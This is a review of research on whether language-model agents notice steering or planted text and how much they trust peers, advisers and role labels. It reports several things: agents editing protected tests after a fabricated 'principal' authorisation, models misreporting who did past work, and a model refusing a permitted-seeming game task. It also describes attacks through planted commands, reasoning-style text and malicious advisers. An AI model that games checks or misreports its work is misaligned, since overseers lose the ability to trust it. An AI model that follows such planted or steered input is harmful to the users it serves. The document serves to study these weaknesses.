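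Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether even genuine reports are about the activations. They put an instruction such as "You are obsessed with X" in the prompt and left the activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often described the instruction as an injected thought. Even when "textual manipulation" was a possible answer, they couldn't reliably tell prompt instructions from injected thoughts. The models may only sense that something is unusual. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) counts such a sense as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and doesn't just translate it directly into words. On either view, a peer might urge caution without knowing whether someone had tampered with it or it had just read a strange message.

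### Training models to notice steering

Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, found that seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reported steering in only 0% to 8% of steered trials. They then briefly trained the models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 new ones. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, reported steering in 95.5% of steered trials and named the concept in 71.2%, while Llama 3 8B reported it in only 43.3%. None of the seven falsely reported steering on unsteered text in this test.

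The skill carried over to steering vectors (the added lists of numbers) that pointed in a similar direction to those used in training. But the trained Gemma 2 9B detected at most 9% of vectors calculated for the same concepts by methods that give quite different directions. A source that knew about the training could choose such a vector to make detection less likely. Training also lowered Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics from 82.8% to 13.0%, though the Qwen models lost less.

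Training models to detect steering didn't make them better at resisting it. Rivera and Africa steered five of the models towards particular wrong answers to 150 factual questions, and all five gave the planted answer more often after training than before. The increase ranged from about 4 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 7B to 25 for Gemma, which went from 14.1% to 39.6%.

Under strong steering, the original models often wrote gibberish, which didn't count as the planted answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's replies were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent and often gave the planted answer, so the comparison doesn't show that noticing the steering made them more likely to follow it. Rivera and Africa suggest that the signal behind a model's report doesn't affect the rest of its answer, and that the training also weakened the models' general robustness.

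Models can also resist steering without being trained to detect it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models towards topics unrelated to the user's question, without telling them. Llama 3.3 70B broke off, started again and gave a better answer in 3.8% of replies, while the four smaller models did so in less than 1%. In one reply, the 70B model drifted from probability to body positions, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to the question. Prompting it to watch for going off topic raised the rate to 14.8%.

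These corrections seem to depend mostly on the model reading what it has just written. An unsteered model given an off-topic opening corrected itself even more often. If a source nudged a peer towards one of two plausible suppliers, the peer would have no such obvious lapse to notice.

### Whether the peer would say anything

Models that can spot planted text when asked almost never mention it otherwise. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant turn in existing conversations and asked 14 models to continue them. Every model mentioned tampering in less than 1% of its replies. In one conversation, about a Holocaust denier, the replacement was an irrelevant passage about a software tool. Claude Sonnet 4 ignored the passage when asked to continue the conversation, but when asked how likely it was that someone had inserted the turn, it said 100%.

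A model may check whether its words were altered only when someone asks. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B predicts the next word more confidently after its own text than after similar text by other models, so it registers the difference in some form. To say whether someone prefilled its reply, however, it uses a different mechanism, which compares the reply with the topic it had settled on while reading the question. In one test, the researchers asked it to think of a food and started its reply with "Haggis is". The model reported the prefill, but stopped doing so when they replaced its internal record of the question with one from a request to describe haggis. This worked even when they made the swap just before the model answered, which suggests that it makes the comparison only when it is about to report.

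Even when a model openly rejects a planted view, it tends to treat that view as its own mistake. After dropping a planted preference for open-plan offices, Opus 4.5 explained, "My first answer leaned toward what sounds good socially." On higher-stakes questions, about ethics and the model's own values, Opus 4.5 resisted planted reasoning more often, in 86.8% of cases, but its balanced accuracy at telling planted text from its own fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, barely above chance. An agent listening to such a model would see it change its mind but would get no sign that a third party was involved.

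These experiments all test one model on its own turns, with no other agent it could warn, and they use models older than today's best. No study has yet shown a steered agent warning a peer.

A steered agent's warning might also be unreliable. Wang and colleagues also asked models about long records of coding work. Claude Opus 4.6 denied having done most of its own successful work, while Gemini 2.5 Pro took credit for a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, adding, "I remember the whole thinking process." Steered models may also misidentify the planted concept. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the concept was. An agent that received such a warning from a peer would know to be careful, but not which of the peer's recommendations to discard.

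## How agents weigh a peer's motives and stated helpfulness

Even without a warning, a listening agent can consider what its peer stands to gain. In the supplier scene, praise for the more expensive firm should count for less if the peer earns a commission on the contract, and for even less if the peer also doesn't care how the purchase turns out. People routinely make such adjustments. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do too.

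### How a rational listener learns from an interested speaker

Wu and colleagues compared the models with a mathematical ideal from research on how people take advice. It starts from the speaker, who cares partly about the listener and partly about itself. If the listener takes action a, the speaker's overall reward is

R(a) = λR_L(a) + (1 − λ)R_S(a)

where R_L is what the listener gains, R_S is what the speaker gains, and λ is the speaker's benevolence. A speaker with λ = 1 cares only about the listener, and one with λ = 0 only about itself. The speaker imagines a listener who takes everything at face value, and chooses a statement u with probability

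P_S(u) ∝ exp(β Σ_a R(a) π(a | u))

Here π(a | u) is the probability that the face-value listener takes action a after hearing u, and β sets how consistently the speaker picks the statement that serves it best.

A vigilant listener works backwards from this. It asks how likely the speaker would be to make the recommendation if the option were good, and how likely if it were bad, then updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

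P(R_L | u) ∝ P_S(u | R_S, R_L, λ) P(R_S) P(R_L) P(λ)

If the listener is unsure about the speaker's benevolence or reward, it averages over the possibilities.

Suppose the more expensive supplier is equally likely to be good, worth +1 to the listening agent, or bad, worth −1. The cheaper supplier is worth 0 to both agents, a commission on the expensive one is worth 1 to the peer, and β is 2. A peer with λ = 0.2 and a commission would recommend the expensive supplier 88% of the time if it were good and 77% of the time if it were bad. After hearing the recommendation, the listener should put the chance that the supplier is good at 0.88/(0.88 + 0.77), or 53%. The other cells are calculated the same way.

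| Peer | No commission | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent (λ = 0.8) | 83% | 79% |
| Mostly self-interested (λ = 0.2) | 60% | 53% |

With these numbers, the commission matters less than the peer's benevolence. A listener that knew about the commission but misjudged the benevolence would still make serious errors.

### When the motive is in plain sight

Wu and colleagues first had GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet play both sides of a two-player game. Player 2 guessed the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in a noisy image, then saw a number from Player 1, who had worked on an easier image with the same answer. The number was either advice Player 1 had chosen to give or Player 1's own answer, which Player 2 had "spied". Player 2 knew which kind of number it was seeing and whether the two players were competing, so nothing about the source was hidden.

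Both models moved further towards a spied answer than towards advice, as people do. They also moved further when the players shared the reward than when they competed for it. Step-by-step reasoning made them move further in every condition, and in three of four cases they moved more than 60% of the distance. People moved 34% of the distance for advice and 37% for spied answers. The models' larger shifts may have been reasonable, because their own first guesses were right only 18% to 44% of the time.

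A further experiment varied the motive more finely. Each scenario described someone recommending an option in finance, property or medicine, and stated both who the speaker was and what reward they would get for the recommendation. Four speakers, ranging from a stranger to a lover, and four rewards gave 16 combinations. In separate conversations, each model rated how good the recommended option was, how trustworthy each speaker was and how attractive each reward was.

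The researchers then calculated three correlations, where 1 means two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The first is between a language model's ratings of the options and people's ratings. The second is between the language model's ratings and the rational model's predictions, which are calculated from the language model's own ratings of trust and reward. The third is between those predictions and people's ratings.

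| Language model | Its ratings and people's | Its ratings and the rational model's | The rational model's ratings and people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| o1 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

Three of these language models scored above 0.9 against people's ratings, but only GPT-4o did so against the rational model. Small models did much worse, as did the reasoning models, particularly when they were helping a user instead of receiving the recommendation themselves. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 as the recipient but −0.14 as a user's assistant. All these models are now old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

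A high correlation with the rational model shows that a language model consistently discounts recommendations from speakers it distrusts, but not that it distrusts the right speakers. A steered peer that seemed benevolent would get a high trust rating, and a perfectly consistent listener would then follow its advice.

### When the sponsor is real

Wu and colleagues next removed the brand and product names from the sponsored segments of 300 randomly chosen YouTube videos. Three models rated each product, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the channel benefited from the deal. The models had to judge the size of the incentive for themselves. The sponsor resembles a hidden source in that it pays someone else to speak for it, but its existence and aim were fairly obvious here.

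The correlation with the rational model fell below 0.2 in all 12 combinations of language model and prompt, and averaged 0.06. In a like-for-like comparison, GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.91 to between −0.01 and 0.12. The study did not compare these results with people's ratings of the videos.

The change of method may explain part of this fall. In the earlier experiment, each model judged all 16 speakers in one conversation, so the differences between them stood out. The models judged the videos one at a time, which is closer to how a listening agent meets a peer. Every video was also sponsored, so motives probably varied less than between an unpaid friend and a well-paid stranger, and less variation tends to lower a correlation. The transcripts contained product information that a sensible listener might use but the rational model leaves out. A low correlation therefore doesn't prove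 that the models believed the advertisements.

The models seem to have overlooked motives that they could have considered. When Wu and colleagues added a sentence asking them to consider the channel's intentions and incentives for recommending the product, the correlation between their ratings and the rational model's rose in all 12 combinations, significantly in eight, and the average rose from 0.06 to 0.18. The highest correlation was 0.31, up from −0.01, for GPT-4o answering directly on a user's behalf. Even there, the rational model accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the ratings. Nobody checked how good the products were, so the improvement is in consistency, not accuracy.

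As in Anthropic's scout experiment, the models acted on the information they had about incentives only when prompted. A hidden source makes the task even harder because the listening agent can't see any incentive to consider.

### When the aim is hidden

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Oktar and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on six recent models an adviser with a hidden aim. The models were Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had to find a safe download of a video-game demo among linked websites, choose the best of several second-hand offers, or decide which of several proposed changes to merge into a program.

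The agents knew the adviser only as "another player", with no rank or expert title. They didn't see the experimenters' instructions to it, which told it to steer them either towards the best option or away from it. The adviser wrote its own argument in one or two sentences, and had to give reasons instead of simply asking for trust. This is close to the case of a plausible peer steered by a hidden third party.

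A malicious adviser's arguments could be quite good. One promoted a 1969 Chevrolet Camaro as a rust-free car with a freshly built engine "for literally half the price" of the others. An honest adviser warned that the same car's price was so far below market that it called for extra caution. In a code-merging task, the malicious adviser objected that the best change might mishandle web addresses containing backslashes, the sort of problem a careful reviewer might raise.

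The table shows the share of tasks the agents solved, averaged over the six models.

| Type of task | No advice | Malicious advice | Good advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation (4 tasks) | 79.2% | 29.2% | 83.3% |
| Code merging (10 tasks) | 66.7% | 40.8% | 98.3% |
| Online shopping (10 tasks) | 67.8% | 21.7% | 91.7% |
| Average | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% |

Malicious advice lowered the average solve rate by 40.6 percentage points, a relative fall of 57%. Good advice raised it by 19.9 points. The malicious adviser lowered every model's solve rate, by between 28 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 48 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. In online shopping, where the agents chose between options labelled A to D, they did slightly worse than chance.

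The agents readily followed both good and malicious advice, which is a lack of vigilance in the sense used here. Good advice removed about 69% of their failures, while malicious advice removed about 57% of their successes. Malicious advice changed the success rate by about twice as many points, but this does not mean it was twice as persuasive, because the agents already solved 71.2% of tasks alone and good advice could add at most 28.8 points.

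The number of tasks is small. Web navigation has only four, so each counts for 25 points on a single run, and Claude Opus 4.8's fall from 75% to 0% rests on those four cases. The instructions also described web navigation as a game. Grok 4.5 had at first refused to continue because the links led to pirated copies, but it dropped its objection when told this was a game. The same framing may have made other models less careful. Still, all six models scored lower in all three kinds of task, so a few unusual cases are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

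### Could the agents tell that the advice was bad?

To test whether the agents followed the malicious adviser because they couldn't judge the options, Robinson and colleagues asked the same models to rate the recommended actions from −1 (leads to failure) to +1 (leads to success). The models rated the malicious adviser's choices −0.47 on average and the honest adviser's +0.54, and all six rated the bad choices significantly lower. They infer that the agents' lack of vigilance doesn't come from an inability to evaluate the options, which leaves misplaced trust as the likely cause.

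An earlier version of the study, from February 2026, supports the first half of this inference. It used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto goals and can make the puzzle unsolvable by pushing one into a corner. Five older models played with an adviser whose aim was hidden from them. GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast could both solve almost every puzzle alone. With a malicious adviser, GPT-5 still solved about 88%, but Grok 4 Fast solved only about 24%, a drop that the difficulty of the puzzles can't explain.

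The newer models also did better when their own valuations determined whether they followed the advice. A defence that checked these valuations first brought the average solve rate under malicious advice back to 66.9%. In most cases, the agents evidently had the information they needed to resist.

Ability may still explain some of the difference between models. Gemini 3.6 Flash separated good choices from bad ones most sharply, with average values of +0.89 and −0.65, and also lost the least to malicious advice. The other five models show little sign of this relationship. Claude Opus 4.8 separated good choices from bad ones least sharply (+0.49 and −0.17) but lost about as much as the average model. In the newer version's Sokoban puzzles, the models judged bad moves less accurately than in the other tasks, yet they lost only 20 points to malicious advice.

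The inference from "able to evaluate" to "too trusting" is weaker, because asking a model for a value may itself prompt scrutiny. The value question that Robinson and colleagues wrote for their defence mentions the danger of virus pages, asks about one plan at a time, leaves out the adviser's argument and presents the model as helping another agent. A model answering it has to consider whether the plan could fail. If the original valuations came from a similar question, the models may have judged the options well only because they were asked to.

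When choosing, by contrast, the agents had the adviser's argument in front of them and had to reply with only a letter or a number, so they might have skipped their own evaluation. The older models' token use in Sokoban fits this explanation. When given malicious advice on a puzzle they could solve alone, they generally used fewer tokens than in unassisted play if they failed and more if they succeeded. They may have followed the ready-made plan instead of thinking about the puzzle, although the token counts can't show whether they adopted the plan or cut back their thinking first.

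A fairer test would ask agents to value the recommended action with the adviser's argument still in view, immediately before the choice in half of the runs and after the choice in the other half. If asking beforehand made agents resist the advice, the problem would be that they don't evaluate advice unless told to. If they gave the action a low value and took it anyway, trust in the adviser would be the better explanation.

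The valuations also don't show whether an agent noticed that its peer was being steered. An agent can rate a link at −0.6 without forming any view of the peer that recommended it. The models rated websites low in general, giving even the correct moves in web navigation only +0.05 on average. The agents gave no reasons for their choices, so the solve rates can't show whether any of them suspected the adviser.

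### How a history of agreement builds trust

In a longer conversation, a peer builds up a track record, and a hidden source could let that record become a good one before it starts steering the peer. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) introduces KAIROS, a benchmark designed to measure how a peer's record affects the listening model. The model takes part in a simulated quiz with three to six other players. It sees everyone's answers from four earlier rounds, including its own, and then a new question that the other players have already answered.

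The researchers first asked each model every question alone, then used its answer to script the other players:

- Supporting players repeat the model's answer, right or wrong.
- "Oppose-hard" players choose the wrong answer that the model finds most plausible, apart from its own.
- "Oppose-easy" players choose the least plausible wrong answer if the model was right, and the correct answer if it was wrong.

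The experimenters wrote the answers but presented them to the model as other players' answers, hiding both that they had written them and that they existed. The players had no goals of their own and offered no arguments.

Song and colleagues use "trust level" to mean the share of earlier rounds in which the players agreed with the model, and they varied it from 0% to 100%. The term is a little misleading because the players earned trust by agreeing with the model even when it was wrong, which showed rapport rather than reliability. The researchers also inferred trust from how often the model changed its answer, whereas Wu and colleagues asked directly about trust.

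Rapport had a clear effect. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B, the largest of the five small open models in the study.

| What the other players did | Result measured | Never agreed before | Always agreed before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the model's correct answer | Model stayed correct | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Pushed a plausible wrong answer | Model stayed correct | 67.5% | 54.0% |
| Pushed an implausible wrong answer | Model stayed correct | 73.6% | 51.2% |
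| Gave the right answer when the model was wrong | Model became correct | 67.1% | 72.5% |
| Repeated the model's wrong answer | Model became correct | 9.2% | 2.9% |

After four rounds of agreement, the model accepted slightly more good corrections but gave up many more correct answers. It abandoned correct answers slightly more often for implausible alternatives than for plausible ones, although before any agreement it had resisted the implausible ones more often.

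We can measure the harm with signal detection theory by counting it as a hit when the model accepts a good correction, and as a false alarm when it abandons a correct answer for an implausible one. As agreement rises from 0% to 100%, sensitivity (d′) falls from about 1.1 to 0.6, and bias (c) moves from about 0.1 to −0.3. Rapport made the model more willing to change its mind but worse at judging when it should. These figures are rough because the questions a model gets wrong on its own are probably harder than the ones it gets right.

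Song and colleagues report that the model's confidence hardly varied with the trust level. They suggest that trust affects which answer a model gives more than how certain it is. An observer looking for a drop in confidence might therefore miss a friendly peer's effect.

Across the five models, average accuracy fell from 57.1% alone to 52.4% with the other players. Song and colleagues explain the loss with a simple sum. If p is the share of questions a model gets right alone, R the share of those it still gets right with other players present, and U the share of its errors that it corrects, then

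change in accuracy = (1 − p)U − p(1 − R)

Suppose a model starts with 60% of its answers right (p), keeps 80% of those (R) and corrects 25% of its wrong ones (U). It would change 10% of all its answers from wrong to right and 12% from right to wrong, so its accuracy would fall by 2 percentage points. Real models also lost more correct answers than they gained.

However, the quiz's design makes such a loss likely. The three kinds of player were equally common, so only about a third of their answers were correct. A model that got more than half of the questions right alone was usually hearing from players who were right less often than it was. The fall in accuracy shows that models listened to unreliable players, but it doesn't show that listening to peers generally makes a model less accurate.

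### Training models on the quiz

Song and colleagues tried two kinds of training on 10,000 quiz questions from other datasets. In supervised fine-tuning, the model was shown the other players' responses and learned to reproduce correct answers. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, it wrote eight responses to each question and learned to favour those that scored above the group's average. The best version of GRPO rewarded only the final answer and put no constraints on the model's reasoning. The table gives average accuracy over the five models.

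| Training | Alone | With other players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 52.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.1% | 45.1% |
| GRPO, best version | 65.6% | 60.7% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the models more compliant. The share of errors they corrected rose by 6.6 percentage points on average, but the share of correct answers they kept fell by 16.3 points. Llama 3.2 3B adopted a correct answer from other players 94.5% of the time after training, up from 44.1%. When the other players pushed a plausible wrong answer, training could make a model perform worse than it had before training.

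The paper is inconsistent about whether GRPO makes models more or less robust to other players. On the averages above, GRPO improved accuracy by about eight points in both settings, but the loss from other players stayed almost unchanged at around five points, so the models did not become noticeably better at judging peers.

Qwen2.5-7B was much harder to mislead when its training examples included other players, though it was less accurate alone. After training with other players, it got 76.7% of a set of difficult reasoning questions right alone and 74.3% in the quiz. After training without them, it got 83.5% right alone but only 65.3% in the quiz. Asking models to debate between different inner voices before answering, and rewarding them for it, brought no further benefit over rewarding correct answers.

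Telling the model to be confident and to judge the other players' answers critically had mixed effects. In the quiz, this prompt raised accuracy with other players present, but it raised accuracy more when the model answered alone, so the loss from other players grew. In later KAIROS tests, the same approach increased the relative loss from 5.7% to 11.3% in models with up to 32 billion parameters, but turned a loss of 3.6% into a gain of 0.1% in larger models. Results from small models may be a poor guide to how the strongest agents respond to such prompts.

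### Calling a peer helpful

A developer might casually introduce a peer as "a helpful assistant", and a steered peer could describe itself the same way. Nobody seems to have tested the effect of this description by itself. Wu and colleagues varied the speaker's relationship to the listener and the payment, Song and colleagues varied past agreement, and Robinson and colleagues called the adviser only "another player". Robinson and colleagues used the word "helpful" only in a warning that the recommendation could be "either helpful or manipulative". In the same warning, they told the agent to ignore advice it thought was wrong, so any effect can't be attributed to the word "helpful" alone.

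A proper test would keep the peer's messages identical and change only how the peer is described, for example from "another agent" to "a helpful agent". It would need both honest and steered peers to distinguish a change in bias from a gain in vigilance. It should also vary who gives the description, because the listening agent has different reasons to believe different sources.

In the rational model, a peer's claim to be helpful carries little weight, since a self-interested peer would make it too. The same claim is more credible in the developer's instructions, but the developer may not know about the hidden source. In the supplier example, if those instructions lead the listening agent to treat a mostly self-interested peer as benevolent, and the agent doesn't know about the commission, it would put the chance that the expensive firm is a good choice at 83%, when the correct figure is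 53%.

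## How role labels and rank change what an agent accepts

A description such as "a helpful agent" can affect trust only if the listening agent connects it with the right speaker, which role labels are meant to make possible. In the supplier scene, the software might deliver the peer's recommendation under the "user" label, which carries authority, or the "tool" label, which carries much less. The developer could also put a title such as "purchasing manager" in front of it. The hidden source benefits if a label or title leads the listening agent to give the message more authority than the peer has.

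### When style outweighs the label

Ye and colleagues measured which role a model assigns internally to a passage. They put the same passages of ordinary web text under each of five labels: system, user, the model's own reasoning, assistant and tool. They then trained a simple classifier, called a role probe, to predict the label from the model's activations. Because the passages were identical, the probe could rely only on differences the labels caused in the activations. Given a new text, the probe estimates the probability of each role for every token.

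The researchers tried the probe on a conversation about gardening. On average, it gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. This hardly changed when they removed all the labels (83%) or put the whole conversation under the user label (85%). In the last case, the probability for "user" was only 2%. The model had evidently identified its reasoning by its writing style.

Ye and colleagues also ran a test that more closely resembles a peer's message. In 200 real conversations, they changed the label on text that people had written to a chatbot from "user" to "tool". In four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, the text still registered as user text with a probability of 76% to 88%, and the probability for "tool" never exceeded 20%.

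The probe's readings also predicted what agents did. An agent had to summarise a web page in which the researchers had planted a command to send out a private file. Nobody told the agent that an outsider existed, though the command itself showed what the outsider wanted. The command's wording stayed the same over 1,000 attempts, while the surrounding text varied. The agent obeyed 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text on the probe, and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly.

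This is a correlation, and the surrounding text may have made the command more convincing in other ways. Another experiment gives better evidence that style matters. Planted text in the style of a model's own reasoning got the model to comply with harmful requests in 61% of attempts, while the same arguments in a different style succeeded in 10%. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that Claude models disowned planted text mainly because its style differed from their own.

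None of these experiments involved a message from a peer. But there is no standard "peer" label, so a peer that writes like a user might gain a user's authority even if the developer delivers its messages as tool output. The developer's own instructions may also lose some authority, because the further a passage was from the start of the text, the less it registered as system text, even when the researchers inserted new system labels. A warning about peers might therefore carry less weight than the developer intended if it comes near the end of a long set of instructions.

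A role probe measures which speaker a passage resembles in the model's internal representations. It doesn't measure whether an agent notices something wrong, and nobody asked the agents whether the planted command looked suspicious.

### When one agent outranks another

*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) paired agents from 14 workplace hierarchies, such as a principal and a teacher or a manager and an employee. In one test, an agent tried to change the other's mind on a subject such as health or finance. In the other, it made a request that a safe model should refuse, sometimes as mild as asking for a dirty joke. The study ran each test both with the senior agent leading and with the junior agent leading. GPT-5 judged whether the other agent gave in, and people agreed with its verdict in 80% to 83% of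 the conversations they checked.

| Model | Persuaded by a junior | Persuaded by a senior | Complied with a junior | Complied with a senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3-Med | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

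Seniority raised persuasion by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points and harmful compliance by 2.0 to 3.7 points. Compliance was rare to begin with, so its increase was large in relative terms, at 29% to 61%. (Elsewhere the paper puts Llama 3.1 70B's compliance with seniors at 6.9%, which would halve the increase for that model.) Larger models were less sensitive to rank. Seniority raised persuasion by 4.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and by 1.8 points in the 72-billion-parameter version.

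No third party directed the speaker, apart from the experimenters who set the task. Most of these speakers also aren't strictly peers, since a manager has formal authority over an employee. The results still matter for steered peers, because a hidden source may be able to give the peer it steers an impressive title.

The speaker's title may not explain the whole gap. After a shared opening, the agents wrote their own messages, and seniors wrote differently from juniors. In a separate test where pairs worked together on a task, senior GPT-4.1 agents used "we" and "our" more often and "I" less often. Senior speakers also always faced junior listeners, so the gap could come partly from the listener's junior role.

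Vijjini and colleagues then described the status effect in the agents' instructions and asked them to show it strongly, weakly or not at all. The table shows the share of conversations in which a junior persuaded the other agent, and the share in which a senior did.

| Instruction | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 15.7% / 18.2% | 20.5% / 26.6% | 25.0% / 30.9% |
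| High effect | 15.5% / 18.0% | 19.8% / 25.9% | 24.1% / 29.7% |
| Low effect | 5.4% / 6.9% | 17.3% / 22.4% | 21.0% / 26.3% |
| No effect | 1.6% / 1.8% | 15.8% / 20.7% | 19.4% / 23.8% |

Asking for a high effect of rank changed almost nothing. When asked for no effect, GPT-5 closed the gap between seniors and juniors by yielding to hardly anyone. If it had only ignored rank, both would still have persuaded it about one time in six. Its harmful compliance also fell to 0.3% or less, which is an improvement, but an agent that nobody can persuade will also reject a peer's good arguments. In signal-detection terms, this looks more like a change in bias than a gain in sensitivity, but the persuasion topics had no right answers, so the study can't establish which it was. The two open models became somewhat harder to persuade but kept most of the gap between seniors and juniors.

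In Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Vijjini plausibly attributes the status effect to models copying the dynamics of human conversation. The effect was about the same in versions of a model from two stages of its later training, which suggests that it arises earlier. However, the comparison didn't include a model without any of that later training.

Rank doesn't always matter. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) presented eight models with a norm and varied the authority behind it, from "a few people mentioned it casually" to an executive mandate. Average conformity was between 80% and 88% at every level and did not tend to rise with authority. The models may have responded to the mere existence of a norm. But they also differed widely from one another, which would make it hard to detect a gap of two to six points like those Vijjini and colleagues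 found.

Developers can also state explicitly which speaker outranks which, but models often fail to apply such rankings. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on conflicting instructions with up to 12 levels of privilege, and even frontier models followed the right ones only about 40% of the time. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models respond more to authority and expertise than to formal priority markers. If so, a peer called "senior purchasing expert" could gain more influence than its role label was meant to allow.

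### Whether a request comes from a user, a tool or another agent

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (*The Dark Side of LLMs*, 2025) found that all 18 models they tested would carry out a harmful request that a hidden attacker sent through a peer, including models that had refused the same request from a user or a retrieved document. Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison on newer models.

The nearest recent experiment, *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026), tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on seven software repairs. Each included a test that no correct repair could pass, and the agents had instructions not to edit the tests. In some runs, a note reported that another agent had edited the test, and added either that nobody had objected or that someone had reversed the change. In others, a message signed "principal" claimed that a human had authorised the edit. Zhang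 had invented both the other agent's edit and the human's permission, and the agents didn't know this.

Agents edited the test in 3 of the 52 runs with the false permission and in none of the 104 runs with a peer's example. GPT-5.6 Sol made two of these edits and Gemini made one, which it undid on the next turn. Three edits are too few to say much about rates, but Sol's reasoning differed more clearly between the two conditions. When it had a full set of tools, it seriously considered the edit in 5 of 7 runs with the false permission and in none of the 13 with a peer's example.

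These agents look much warier of peers than the 2025 models, but the test was also easier. The peer only set an example and didn't ask or argue for anything. In most runs, the instructions also told the agents never to treat a peer's behaviour as permission, but gave no similar warning about messages that claimed to grant permission. The warning can't be the whole explanation, because 30 of the runs with a peer's example used simpler instructions without it, and no agent edited the test in those either. Both kinds of note arrived in the user's message, so the experiment compares claims of authority, not the channels they arrive through.

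Some agents also showed suspicion in their reasoning. Fable rejected the false permission because a permission from that source could not override the standing rule, and Gemini often suspected that the peer's example was a trap. When Zhang put agents in teams of three with a shared message board, they usually checked a peer's diagnosis against the code before acting on it. However, no hidden source was steering any agent in those teams, and the code made the diagnoses easy to check.

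Older evidence suggests the opposite of the 2025 result. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave agents $10 and let them send some of it to another player, who would receive three times that amount and could return part of it. Most models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, sent more when told the other player was human than when told it was a language-model agent. Compared with a player of unstated identity, Vicuna-33B sent 40 cents more to a human and 84 cents less to an agent. The game did not include a hidden third party.

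A model can trust agents less than it trusts humans and still obey agents more readily. Sending money relies on the other player's goodwill, but an agent can carry out a peer's request without considering goodwill, because it may treat the request as the next step of its task. Lupinacci and colleagues suggest that safety mechanisms built for conversations with humans don't carry over to requests from agents. On that view, a peer's request succeeds because it doesn't trigger a refusal, however little the model would trust the peer if it considered the question.

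The trust a model expresses can differ from the trust it acts on. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) asked eight models from 2024 or earlier to rate their trust in human experts and in algorithms from 1 to 100. Every model rated the experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. The study then showed the models ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the outcomes, and asked them to bet on one of the two. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The expert and the algorithm were each the better predictor in half of the trials, so a model that always chose the better one would have backed each equally often. The models backed the algorithm in about 70% of bets on student performance and on reoffending. For heart disease, they chose the algorithm 53% of the time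 and the expert 35%, with no preference in the rest.

### The same message under different labels

Other experiments kept the message the same and changed only its stated source. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions and added a note saying, without any arguments, that a number of friends, experts or other language models had all given a certain answer. The models didn't know that the researchers had made up these answers and that half of them were right.

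The expert label had a large effect. When the note cited nine respondents who were all wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer at the following rates.

| Type of question | Experts | Other language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

The models would have got some of these questions wrong anyway, so the difference between the columns is more informative than either figure alone. The expert label also made them more likely to accept correct answers. Friends had about as much influence as other language models, so being human gave a source no extra influence without the expert label. In a further test, one human and one language model disagreed. When a model changed its original answer, it moved towards a human expert in 81% to 95% of cases, depending on question type, but towards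 a friend in only 28% to 40%.

Labels that don't indicate competence can also affect what an agent accepts. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The researchers scripted these answers without telling the models. They told each model which group it belonged to, except in the unlabelled condition and the tests of safety credentials. The table shows how often the models switched to their peers' answer when they had to reply without reasoning first.

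| Label on the peers | Models that yielded |
|---|---|
| None | 13.3% |
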